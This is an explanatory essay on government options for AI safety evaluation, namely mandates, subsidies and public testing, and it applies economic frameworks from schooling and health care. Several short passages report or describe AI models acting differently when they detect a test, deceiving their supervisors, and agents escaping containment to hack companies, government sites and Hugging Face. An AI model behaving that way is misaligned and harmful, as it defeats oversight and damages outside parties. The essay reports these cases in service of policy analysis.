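# How governments can require, subsidise or provide AI safety evaluation

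## What AI safety evaluation is and what a government can do to secure it

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI system, or the practices of the company that builds it, to find out whether it could cause serious harm. A tester might try to get a chatbot to help plan a cyberattack, or check whether a thief could copy the model off the company's servers. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several laws identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses performance, counting a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

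If an AI model helps someone break into a hospital's network, the damage falls on the hospital, which never agreed to the risk. Governments have a reason to prevent such harm that developers only partly share, and a developer also has a financial stake when it decides whether its own product is safe enough to release. A government that wants more or better safety evaluation than developers obtain on their own can require it by law, pay part of the cost, or have its own staff do it. Economists have long compared these options in schooling and health care, most usefully in a framework by James Poterba. Applying that comparison to AI requires a fairly exact description of what the government would require, pay for or do.

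### The model, the company's security and its governance

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides evaluations by what the evaluator examines. Model evaluation covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and studies of its effects on users and society. Security evaluation checks whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal or tamper with the model. Governance evaluation covers how the company makes decisions, for instance who can stop a release and whether managers follow the published safety policy.

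Brundage and colleagues argue that looking only at the model leads to wrong conclusions about risk. A company may use a dangerous model only internally, where tests of its public products would not cover it. Good test results for a model's safeguards also give little assurance if an outsider can steal the model and remove the safeguards.

Writers use the word "audit" in different ways, which causes some confusion. Stein and colleagues use it for nearly all outside scrutiny. It is more useful to define an audit narrowly, as an evaluation that checks a company's conduct or claims against a stated rule or standard. For example, a test of how well a model writes malicious code is an evaluation but not an audit, while an audit would check that the developer ran the test, as its own policy promised, and acted on the result.

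An audit therefore needs a standard to check against, and AI standards are underdeveloped. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI evaluation also lacked a rigorous science. Much testing is still exploratory, meant to find out what a standard should include.

### Devising the test, collecting the evidence, judging it

Stein and colleagues also split any evaluation into three steps: devising the test, collecting the evidence and judging what the evidence means. In car safety, an example the Associated Press used in a story carried as HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), one public body does all three. The American road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, and its researchers analyse the data, publish it and set national standards.

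Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found large differences in how public bodies and private auditors divide the work. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and the public body only judges the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm to outsiders was large and uncertain, where the information was sensitive, and where checking a company's claims was expensive. The study does not measure how well the audits work, so it leaves open whether governments chose the right arrangements.

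Devising the test may be the hardest step in evaluating AI, and hiring more staff to run a poor test would not fix it. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, current techniques often fail to predict how a model will perform in the real world, sometimes because the test environment differs too much from real conditions.

It also matters who judges the models. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary, classified assessment of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. Developers who take part may have to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet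 it, so no outside technical expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Keeping a test of hacking ability secret is reasonable, since a published test could guide attackers, but secrecy does not require one official to hold both jobs. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, as assessors and leaving the final decision with the government.

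### How much the evaluator can see

Black-box access means that the evaluator works only with a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a tester might send several hundred versions of a request for help breaking into a power company's network and count how often the model complies. The tester needs little beyond what an ordinary customer has.

White-box access means that the evaluator can also see the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour), its internal workings or its training. With this access, the evaluator can record the activity inside the model while it answers and look for a pattern that tends to appear when a prompt resembles a test. If the pattern appears, good answers are weaker evidence of safety, because the model may behave differently with real users, and the evaluator could not settle whether it does by reading the answers alone.

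Many arrangements fall in between. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said in its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. The evaluators may still see only inputs and outputs, but they learn what the model could do for someone who had got around the safeguards.

For an audit of the company, access also includes governance records, figures on how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, which they equate with the best of current practice, the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right,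 no evaluator could currently comply with a law that required audits to rule out significant deception. Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access like that of its employees, is one way to learn more about the company. The EU's AI Office has sought expert advice on it through the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

### Who evaluates frontier models at the end of 2026

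The main evaluators make a short list.

- Developers' own staff test models before release and publish part of what they find, usually in a "system card" that accompanies the model.
- METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer by itself) can finish without help.
- Apollo Research, a British firm, tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them.
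- Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science and technology department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was CAISI until recently, also tests unreleased models by agreement, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.
- The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and may run evaluations of its own.

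Other governments have followed. *A five-step roadmap* counts eleven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something similar, including India and Singapore.

The British and American institutes test models only by agreement, so a developer can refuse them access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) includes the complaint that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". That overstates the problem, since the institutes are neither part of the companies nor vendors selected by them, but it is close to the truth about who controls access. The EU is the exception, because its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Office sent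 its first formal requests for information in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects they covered.

### Mandate, subsidy and public provision

A mandate is a legal duty to obtain an evaluation, normally at the developer's own expense. US states use mandates for childhood vaccination. They require certain vaccines for school enrolment, with exemptions that vary by state, and parents are responsible for getting their children vaccinated. The state does not have to provide the vaccinations itself. In AI, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

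A subsidy is public money, or a tax reduction, that lowers the cost of buying or supplying evaluation. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, subsidises the buyer. The patient chooses a doctor or hospital, usually a private one, and the federal government pays most of the bill. For some services, such as flu vaccinations, it pays the whole bill, so a subsidy can cover the full price while the supplier stays private. A government can also subsidise suppliers. Britain has an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new evaluation technology. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the AI Security Institute to complement the fund by helping private firms become trusted evaluators.

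Public provision means that a government body evaluates AI safety with its own staff, as the AI Security Institute does. State schools are similar, in that the government hires the teachers, usually owns the building and charges no fee.

Real programmes usually combine these approaches, because who orders a service, who pays for it and who performs it are separate questions. American vaccination mandates come with a federal subsidy programme that buys doses for uninsured children. Governments make education compulsory and also run schools. New York's AI testing programme, which the governor launched in November 2026, also mixes the roles. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the state set up the programme, but more than 80 scientists will contribute to it through a centre at Binghamton University, with computing power from a public-private partnership.

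| | Who orders it | Who pays | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-entry vaccination (US) | State law | Insurers, families or public programmes | Private doctors and public clinics |
| Medicare | Nobody; the patient seeks care | Mostly the federal government | Mostly private hospitals and doctors |
| State schools | Law makes education compulsory | Taxpayers | Public employees |
| Model evaluation under the EU's AI Act | EU law | The developer | The developer or evaluators it engages |
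| Britain's pre-release testing | Nobody; developers agree to it | Taxpayers | AI Security Institute staff |
| New York's programme | The state | The state, with shared computing | University scientists |

The entry in Britain's row is "nobody" because public provision determines who does the evaluation but gives the government no power to make a developer submit to it. A government that wants to provide evaluation and compel developers to undergo it has to legislate for that power separately.

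### The order of decisions

Officials choosing among these approaches should first identify what is missing, which varies considerably from place to place. Britain's institute has staff and is well funded compared with its peers, but it has no right to access developers' models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The AI minister conceded, however, that a country reliant on someone else's technology cannot count on permanent access.

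The American centre looks like the opposite case. By May it had agreements with all five major US developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and the Associated Press found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. New York has scientists and computing power but can study only what companies disclose publicly. The AI Office has legal powers, but Martino Lena argues that it enforces definitions of safety that developers partly write themselves. A larger grant would probably help the American centre, but it would do very little about Britain's problem or New York's.

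The next step is to check whether each instrument would close the gap. For example, a subsidy cannot get evaluators access that a developer does not want to give, and a legal duty to hire evaluators does not produce people who can do the job. Once an instrument fits, the official has to decide who picks the evaluator, how much the evaluator may see, who reads the results and what happens after a bad result.

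Someone then has to check that the subsidy or mandate works. A subsidy may crowd out private spending, meaning that public money replaces what would have been spent anyway. Under a mandate, the evaluator may tell the paying client what the client wants to hear. One remedy is a back-check, in which a second evaluator repeats part of the evaluation to see whether the first reported truthfully. It is best to plan for this at the start, because the second evaluator will need the same access as the first.

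## The test economists use to choose an instrument in education and health

American governments run most schools, but they leave most medical care to private doctors and hospitals and pay part of the bill. Poterba (1996), in *Government Intervention in the Markets for Education and Health Care*, asked why the two services had turned out so differently, and whether economics gives good reasons for choosing a mandate, a subsidy or public provision. He did not write a checklist, but an official can turn his chapter into one:

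- How much of the service would people buy with no intervention, and how far short is that of what society needs?
- If the price fell, how much more would they buy?
- Do buyers' needs differ enough that they should choose for themselves?
- Could a supplier collect the subsidy with something that only looks like the service?
- Are there enough competent suppliers for everyone whom a mandate would oblige to buy?
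- Can the government describe what it wants well enough to leave the work to others?
- What would it cost the government to do the work itself, including the cost of raising the taxes?

The case for public support depends partly on what people would buy without it, which is easy to overlook. The usual argument for supporting schooling is an externality, meaning a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the transaction. A literate population can keep records and read campaign leaflets, which helps everyone. But reading is so useful to the child that nearly all parents might pay for it without state support. A reading subsidy would then produce hardly any extra reading, even though literacy benefits outsiders. The benefit that matters for policy is the one outsiders get from schooling beyond the level parents would choose, and Poterba found almost no research that measured it. He also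 treated doing nothing as a serious option, since an intervention can cost more than the problem it solves.

### When a lower price changes what people buy

The effect of a subsidy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount bought when the price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is −0.2, a price cut of 10 per cent raises purchases by about 2 per cent. But the government pays the subsidy on every purchase, including those people would have made at the old price.

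Elasticities are hard to measure in health care because people who expect to be ill buy more generous insurance. They use a lot of care partly because of their health and partly because their insurance lowers the price they pay. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s separated the two by randomly assigning families to plans that left them paying different shares of their medical bills, so researchers could attribute differences in the use of care to price. Among households paying more than a quarter of their bills, demand for medical care overall had an elasticity of −0.22. Demand for care given to people who were well was about three times as responsive to price as demand for hospital care.

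| What people buy | Price elasticity of demand | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.16 | Comparison of local school spending in California |
| Hospital care | −0.14 | RAND experiment |
| All medical care | −0.22 | RAND experiment |
| Care for people who are well | −0.43 | RAND experiment |
| Health insurance | −1 to −2 | A 1980s tax cut on insurance for the self-employed |

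The other estimates are less secure. Studies of schooling usually compare spending across towns and assume that each town spends what its median voter wants, although state limits on property tax may influence spending more. The insurance figure comes from the few years around a tax reform, and Poterba, who produced it with Jonathan Gruber, thought it might overstate the long-run response. Even so, the estimated response to price is much larger for insurance than for the rest. A subsidy could bring many more people into health insurance while doing little to increase schooling. The choice of what to subsidise within a sector also matters. If the aim is that everyone can see a doctor when they need one, subsidising insurance will probably achieve more per dollar than subsidising appointments.

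An average elasticity can mislead if buyers differ. Suppose that careful parents respond strongly to a subsidy for schooling and neglectful parents hardly respond at all. Total schooling might rise a fair amount, but almost none of the increase would reach the children the government was worried about. Poterba gave wide variation in elasticity, and uncertainty about it, as reasons to avoid subsidies.

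The main attraction of a subsidy is that buyers still choose the supplier and the amount, which is valuable when needs vary. A family with a deaf child and a family with a gifted musician want different schools, and a subsidy lets each look for a suitable one. But buyers must be able to tell good service from bad. Patients often cannot, because few people have the same serious illness often enough to compare treatments.

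Subsidies also tempt people to relabel other spending so that it qualifies. If the state paid part of all school fees without carefully defining a school, a school could organise family holidays, call them field trips and add the cost to tuition. Poterba called these "sham transactions", which waste public money and may leave a child with less education than the government thinks it has bought. American student loans, which the federal government guarantees, have had a similar problem. Economists for Inclusive Prosperity's *An Expanded View of Government's Role in Providing Social Insurance* (2019) describes colleges that took loan money without providing an education of matching quality. Students could not easily judge quality in advance, regulators failed to police it, and the students still owed the money.

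Some subsidies come through the tax system. A deduction from taxable income is worth more to someone who pays a higher rate of tax, so the subsidy is largest for the buyers who need it least. Its size also changes whenever the legislature changes tax rates, even if the reasons are unrelated to schools or hospitals.

### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A government can set the price with a subsidy, without being sure how much people will buy, or set the quantity with a mandate, without being sure what complying will cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which kind of uncertainty is worse when controlling things like pollution. Poterba borrowed the argument to compare subsidies with mandates.

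If the government knew all the costs and benefits, it could either order the best quantity or announce the price that would lead producers to choose that quantity, and the result would be the same. The choice matters when the government has to act on an estimate of costs and the producers later discover the true figure.

Let q be the quantity produced, and let q̂ be the quantity that the government would order, at which it expects the last unit to bring a benefit equal to its cost. Near q̂, the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is

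C′ + α + C″(q − q̂).

C′ is the government's estimate of marginal cost at q̂, and α is the error in that estimate, which averages zero and has variance σ². C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises with output. The marginal benefit is

B′ + B″(q − q̂),

where B″ is negative, because each extra unit adds less than the one before. Since q̂ is the best quantity to order, B′ equals C′.

If the government orders q̂, it gets q̂ whatever the costs turn out to be. If it sets a price instead, the best price is C′. Producers expand output until their true marginal cost equals that price, so they produce q̂ − α/C″, which is less than q̂ when costs are unexpectedly high and more when they are unexpectedly low.

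This has two effects. Missing the intended quantity reduces benefits on average, because a shortfall loses more than an equal excess gains. The average loss is σ²B″/2C″², which is a negative number. On the other side, producers make less when production is expensive and more when it is cheap, and this saves σ²/2C″ on average. Adding the two gives the advantage of prices over quantities:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/2C″².

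Prices are better when Δ is positive, and quantities are better when it is negative. Since everything else in the expression is positive, the sign of Δ depends only on whether marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls.

Suppose that marginal cost rises by $2 with each extra unit and that the government's estimate of it is typically wrong by $10. A price set by the government will then miss the intended quantity by about five units. If marginal benefit falls by $6 per unit, missing the target costs $75 on average and the producers' flexibility saves $25, so fixing the quantity is better by $50. If marginal benefit falls by only $1 per unit, missing the target costs $12.50 and the flexibility still saves $25, so setting a price is better by $12.50.

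Fixing a quantity therefore works better than setting a price when benefits fall sharply below some threshold. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that requires a certain number of flights. Too few would be disastrous and extra ones would be useless, so it is better for the government to order the number needed and accept that some will be expensive. Offering airlines a price for each flight would give the job to the cheapest aircraft, but it might bring too few or too many. The benefits of clean water may also drop sharply once pollution makes a river unfit for swimming.

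The number of producers matters too. If several producers share the output and their costs vary independently, one producer's shortfall tends to offset another's excess, and a price shifts work to the producers whose costs turn out to be lower. In the example where quantities had a $50 advantage, dividing the output among four such producers, with the total cost curve unchanged, would instead give a price a $6.25 advantage. If all the producers use the same technology and their costs rise together, dividing the work among them does not change the original advantage.

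Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula, but only if unexpected changes in benefits and costs are unrelated. If the service tends to be most valuable when it is most expensive to produce, producers who face a fixed price cut back when it is needed most. This strengthens the case for fixing the quantity.

Weitzman also left out practical matters that could easily decide a real case. It may be impossible to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine but straightforward to check that the mine has installed particular equipment. A price per unit of pollution then cannot work, whatever the slopes of the curves. The formula also assumes that the uncertainty about costs is fairly small. For harms that cross borders, Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same comparison of slopes still gives each jurisdiction its best choice,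 provided that the uncertainties are independent across jurisdictions.

### What a mandate costs and who pays

A mandate ensures that everyone gets at least a certain amount of a good or service, which is why governments use it for vaccination and basic schooling. It can set a minimum and let people buy more, or it can specify exactly what they must buy. Specifying the exact purchase produces more equality but removes the buyer's choice.

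Mandates are also popular because they do not appear in the government's budget. Poterba observed that new taxes seem to meet more political opposition than new mandates with the same economic effect. This is a reason to use a mandate, but also to be suspicious of one, because nobody has to vote on the expense.

A mandate works badly when buyers have little choice of supplier. If a district has only one hospital that supplies the service, ordering everyone to buy it mainly gives the hospital more bargaining power. The problem is worse in health insurance, where insurers may refuse to offer a policy at all if they expect mostly sick people to buy it. Requiring sick people to have insurance will not help them if nobody will sell it to them.

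Lawrence Summers made the best-known argument for mandates in 1989. If a benefit costs an employer $100 a month for each worker, and each worker values it at $80, then under a mandate wages can fall by up to $80 without making the job less attractive. The mandate therefore discourages employment about as much as a $20 tax. If the government instead provided the same benefit to everyone, working or not, and paid for it with a $100 tax on each job, workers would not see the benefit as part of their pay, and the whole $100 would discourage employment. The cost of a mandate to the economy therefore depends on the gap between what the service costs and what it is worth to the people who end up paying for it.

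Gruber (1994) tested this on American laws that required health insurance to cover childbirth in the same way as other conditions, which made it more expensive to insure women of childbearing age. He measured how the wages of the people affected changed relative to other workers' wages, then compared the result between states that had passed such a law and states that had not. He compared states because women's wages might have been changing everywhere for some other reason. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, the wages of the affected groups fell by the full cost of the coverage. Gruber found little effect on how much they worked.

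Summers would have predicted this, and it is good evidence that a mandate need not destroy jobs. It is less reassuring about fairness, because the law required employers and insurers to pay, but the women who stood to benefit paid instead. Summers acknowledged that mandates on employers do nothing for people without jobs, cannot redistribute income, and may cause unemployment where wages cannot fall, such as under a minimum wage. His argument is also much weaker when most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, because the buyer then values the service at far less than it costs.

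### When the government should do the work itself

Public provision gives the government control over a service that is hard to specify. Poterba suggested this may be one reason governments run schools, since it is hard to write down everything a good curriculum and a fair classroom involve. A private school might expel a disruptive child or charge the parents extra. A government that objects to both may find it easier to run the school than to regulate every such decision. Poterba was not fully convinced by this explanation, however, because accredited private schools exist and seem to manage.

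Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) turned this into a model in *The Proper Scope of Government*, with prisons as their main example. They assumed that no contract can cover everything that might come up in a prison. The contractor decides whatever the contract leaves open if the prison is private, and the government does if it is public.

The manager of the prison can put effort into two things. Effort e goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), as when the manager hires cheaper guards and violence increases. Effort i goes into improving quality, which brings a net gain of β(i). Society would want the manager to choose e and i to maximise

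c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

The contractor's payoff leaves out b(e), the damage from cutting costs, because that damage falls on somebody else, so the contractor cuts costs too much. The contractor also puts too little effort into improvement, because half of the reward goes to the government. A public employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change and receives an even smaller share of the gains, partly because the government can replace the employee and keep some of the ideas. Public prisons therefore cut costs less and improve less than private ones.

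In this model, private provision is usually cheaper, and its quality can be higher or lower than the government's. The case for public provision is strongest when cost-cutting does a lot of damage that a contract cannot forbid and new ideas for improving the service matter little. Hart and colleagues mostly left competition between contractors out of the model, but expected it would usually strengthen the case for private supply. They also noted that a regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract. The same problem can therefore arise under a mandate, when a private supplier meets every written requirement but saves money on something the rules omit.

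Cutler (2002), in *Health Care and the Public Sector*, applied the argument to hospitals that skimp on care where patients will not notice. He thought it might help explain why medicine has relied so heavily on non-profit hospitals and professional oaths, which give doctors reasons other than money to do the job properly. He said it was unknown whether the skimping is common enough to justify public hospitals.

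Despite these advantages, economists have generally expected governments to be inefficient producers. Public managers face less competition and can't use profit to judge which services people want, so they may provide too much or the wrong thing. The older evidence on hospitals is mixed. One study that Poterba cites found longer stays in Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals than in private ones, but also fewer staff per patient. Another found no marked difference in costs between public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals. In mental health care, private services were substantially cheaper.

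Comparisons like these are difficult because public and private hospitals treat different patients. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2022) addresses this problem by studying ambulance calls. American veterans aged 65 and over can use the VA's own hospitals, which are staffed by government doctors, or private hospitals at Medicare's expense. When a veteran calls an ambulance, several companies may serve the area, and some take veterans to the VA more often than others do. Among similar patients in the same postal district, which company responds is largely a matter of luck, so luck helps determine whether a veteran goes to a public or a private hospital.

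The study covered 401,319 ambulance rides between 2001 and 2014. Going to a VA hospital reduced the chance of dying within 28 days by 4.5 percentage points, or 46 per cent. Spending over the same period was $2,598, or 21 per cent, lower. Most of the survival gain came in the first week, and the gain lasted, so the VA was not just postponing deaths by a few weeks.

The estimate of the mortality effect is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.0 percentage points, so the benefit could be modest or very large. A simple comparison of veterans at the two kinds of hospital gave a smaller estimate of 2.4 points, which Chan and colleagues think is because sicker veterans tend to go to the VA. The method would fail if the ambulance companies that favour the VA also carried healthier people. To check, the researchers compared the patients carried by different companies and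 added controls for each company's other passengers, and the result held up.

It is less clear whether public ownership itself saved lives. The VA employs its own doctors, keeps shared electronic records and already knows many of its patients, and any of these might explain the result. Chan and colleagues could not test these explanations directly within the VA, so they looked at veterans who used only private hospitals. Before 2010, these patients gained almost nothing from being taken to their usual hospital. After federal policy began to push private hospitals towards electronic records and coordinated care, the gain rose to about 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that a private organisation could copy part of the VA's advantage if it had the same information about its patients. Chan and colleagues also cite a study of military mothers who moved between deliveries and so gave birth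 in different hospitals. It found that private hospitals cost more and had fewer complications. The ambulance study is therefore strong evidence that public provision need not be worse, but not that it is generally better.

The remaining cost comes from raising taxes. When a government raises a dollar of tax, people change their behaviour to avoid some of it, for instance by working less, so the economy loses more than the dollar collected. Economists call this extra loss per dollar λ, so a public service with a budget of C costs society (1 + λ)C. Poterba gives λ as about 0.30 for the American tax system as a whole, which means a programme with a budget of $10 million costs society about $13 million. This estimate comes from research of the 1980s, and λ will differ between countries and taxes, but assuming it is zero would certainly be wrong.

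Poterba lists λ as a disadvantage of public provision, but it also applies to subsidies, because they too are funded by taxes. A public body that charges its users, as state universities partly do, avoids some of it. A mandate avoids almost all of it, which is a large part of the economic case for mandates.

### Public money that replaces private money

Sam Peltzman showed in 1973 that a free public school can crowd out so much private spending that the total spent on education falls. For example, some parents would pay $6,000 a year for a private school. If the government opens a free school that spends $5,000 on each pupil, they may well prefer it, even though it is slightly worse, because they save $6,000. Spending on their child's education then falls by $1,000, and taxpayers are $5,000 worse off before counting λ.

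The effect depends on the service being all or nothing. Parents cannot easily send a child to the free school and spend $1,000 to make it as good as the private one. If the government had given them $5,000 towards the fees of any school, they would probably have kept the child at the private school or chosen a better one. There would still be crowding out, since much of the public money would replace their own, but the child's education would not get worse. However, parents who would have spent only $2,000 get a much better school than before, and total spending rises if there are enough of them.

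The expansion of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for poor people, let economists measure crowding out. In the 1980s and 1990s the programme opened to people with somewhat higher incomes, some of whom already had private insurance. Cutler reports estimates that falls in private cover offset up to half of the increase in public cover. On the highest estimate, every hundred people who joined Medicaid raised the number of insured people by only about fifty.

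Cutler still thought the expansion was probably worth the money, because even small improvements in health are very valuable. A programme with heavy crowding out can therefore be worthwhile, but an official who counts everyone enrolled as a success will overstate what it achieved, in this case by up to a factor of two.

### Building capacity and moving authority

Poterba's account of three instruments mostly assumes that capable suppliers already exist. Education researchers have been less inclined to assume this, perhaps because they have seen so many reforms reach schools that did not know how to carry them out. McDonnell and Elmore (1987) drew on studies of how education policies had worked in practice and divided instruments into four types: mandates, inducements, capacity-building and system-changing. Inducements are close to Poterba's subsidies.

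Capacity-building means paying now so that someone can do the work later. For example, if the number of surgeons stays the same, paying for more operations does little in the short run and may simply raise surgeons' fees. Training more surgeons would help, but it produces no operations for years. Poterba mentions grants to medical schools but groups them with the other subsidies, which obscures this difference in timing. A government that intends to impose a mandate may have to start building capacity well before the mandate takes effect.

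System-changing means moving decision-making authority from one body to another. School vouchers can do this by letting parents decide where the money for their child goes, a decision officials make when the district assigns each child to a school. The budget, teachers and buildings might all stay the same at first, but schools now have to please parents instead of officials.

Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, a survey of many such schemes, describes capacity-building as a way for government to act at a distance. Schneider and Ingram's *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* has a longer list of tools that also includes public exhortation and learning. Its most useful point is that every tool rests on an assumption about why people are not already doing what the government wants. A subsidy makes sense if they find it too expensive, and training if they do not know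 how. If they know how and can afford it but do not want to, neither is likely to work, and a mandate or a change of authority is more likely to.

### Why the framework does not explain what governments do

Poterba concluded that economics could not explain why government treats schools and health care differently. The arguments for supporting a child's education seem to apply at least as strongly before the age of five as after it. Yet in 1991 about 91 per cent of American school pupils were in public schools, while 62 per cent of children in nursery school were in private ones. The benefits for veterans of the Second World War are just as puzzling. Congress gave them medical care through government hospitals and education through something like a voucher, the reverse of how the country treats everyone else.

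History explains the choice of instrument better than this test does. Public schooling in America goes back to a Massachusetts law of 1647, which required towns with at least fifty families to hire a teacher. Its stated purpose was to stop Satan keeping people from the Scriptures. Congress passed Medicare in 1965 mainly because old people had trouble getting care, and only 56 per cent of them had health insurance just before the programme began. Its supporters limited it to the elderly, which made it harder for the doctors' lobby to attack. In neither case did legislators start with a market failure and look for the instrument that fitted it.

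This mismatch would be a serious objection if the framework were meant to predict what governments do, but the framework could still be right about what they should do. In a comment printed with Poterba's chapter, Richard Zeckhauser says the mismatch probably means that many policies are far from the best available. He also raises the possibility that the choice of instrument makes little difference over a wide range, so that a government could run hospitals for veterans or pay private ones and do about equally well. He adds that few observers believe this. Chan and colleagues' results give some reason to agree with those observers, at least for emergency care.

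Zeckhauser's other, more damaging criticism is of what he calls the "Aha, the Externality" syndrome. Economists find a market failure, as they nearly always can, and discuss how the government should intervene without first asking how large the failure is or how the alternatives, including doing nothing, would perform. Poterba had made much the same complaint about his profession, but his own chapter has this problem too, since he lists four possible failures in the market for education and cannot estimate the size of any of them.

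Applying the test therefore requires measurements. Weitzman's formula requires the slopes of two curves, and for most public services nobody has measured either. An elasticity borrowed from another service could be wrong by a factor of five or more, as the gap between medical care and health insurance shows. Without these measurements, an official who has correctly identified an externality in child care still does not know whether the right subsidy is $500, $1,000 or nothing.

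## Where AI evaluation differs from schooling and health care

Developers of frontier models already do a fair amount of testing that no law requires. As with the reading subsidy that produces hardly any extra reading, the case for intervention depends on what they leave undone. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that developers want people to use their products, and that polls in America and Europe find the public sceptical of AI. He thinks many people at these companies also worry about the risks, partly because they work with models that the public has not seen.

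Commercial motives probably lead developers to test most for faults that customers would notice. A developer has a strong reason to check whether its coding assistant deletes customers' files, but less reason to check whether the assistant could help someone hack a water company, which may not be a customer.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Developers' own testing did not prevent a series of incidents in 2026. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes AI agents escaping the closed environments meant to contain them and hacking into other companies over the summer. Nearly all the cases became known only afterwards. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* mentions agents interfering with US government websites and healthcare data.

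Liability could make developers give more weight to such harm. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, a legal non-profit in California has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If developers expected to pay for all the damage their models cause, they would have a financial reason to look for it in advance. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest potential harms.

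Developers may well spend too little on testing, but these incidents do not prove it, because it is also possible that nobody knew of a test that would have caught the problem. A mandate or a subsidy can increase spending, but spending more on current methods will achieve much less if the right ones do not exist.

### Test methods that rivals can use free

Good evaluation methods are lacking partly because whoever invents one cannot keep most of the benefit. If a developer finds a reliable way to measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and publishes it, rivals can use the method for free and the public is safer without paying for it. Economists call such a method a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid.

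Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A test's producer captures only a fraction α of the test's value to society, and stops spending when another dollar would bring the producer less than a dollar back. For example, suppose spending $I million on a test creates benefits worth $8√I million. The best amount for society is $16 million, but a producer who captures a quarter of the benefit will spend only $1 million.

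Those figures are invented, and Esposito and Zhang do not estimate α for real tests. Their conclusion that private producers spend too little follows almost directly from assuming that α is below one. The assumption is reasonable, but officials cannot use the model to work out how large the shortfall is. Non-profits such as METR already fill some of it.

Good tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang write a model's published score as

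s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the test. Validity is a sum over the test's questions:

B = Σ ω φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

For each question, ω is its weight, θ is its difficulty, and z is how far developers or models have already seen it or prepared for it. The ability of the best models is c, and φ is largest for questions near the limit of what those models can do. If every leading model can answer the same eighty out of a hundred equally weighted questions, only twenty still distinguish between them. If ten of those have leaked into the training data, ten useful questions remain. This can happen quickly, as when models outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks designed to be difficult, within eighteen months of its release.

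Replacing the questions requires experts near the top of their fields, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise steeply as models improve. They show that professionals with this kind of judgement earn more, using data on more than a thousand people from one labour platform, micro1. This makes rising costs plausible, but data on pay from a single platform isn't enough to tell how fast the cost of safety tests will grow.

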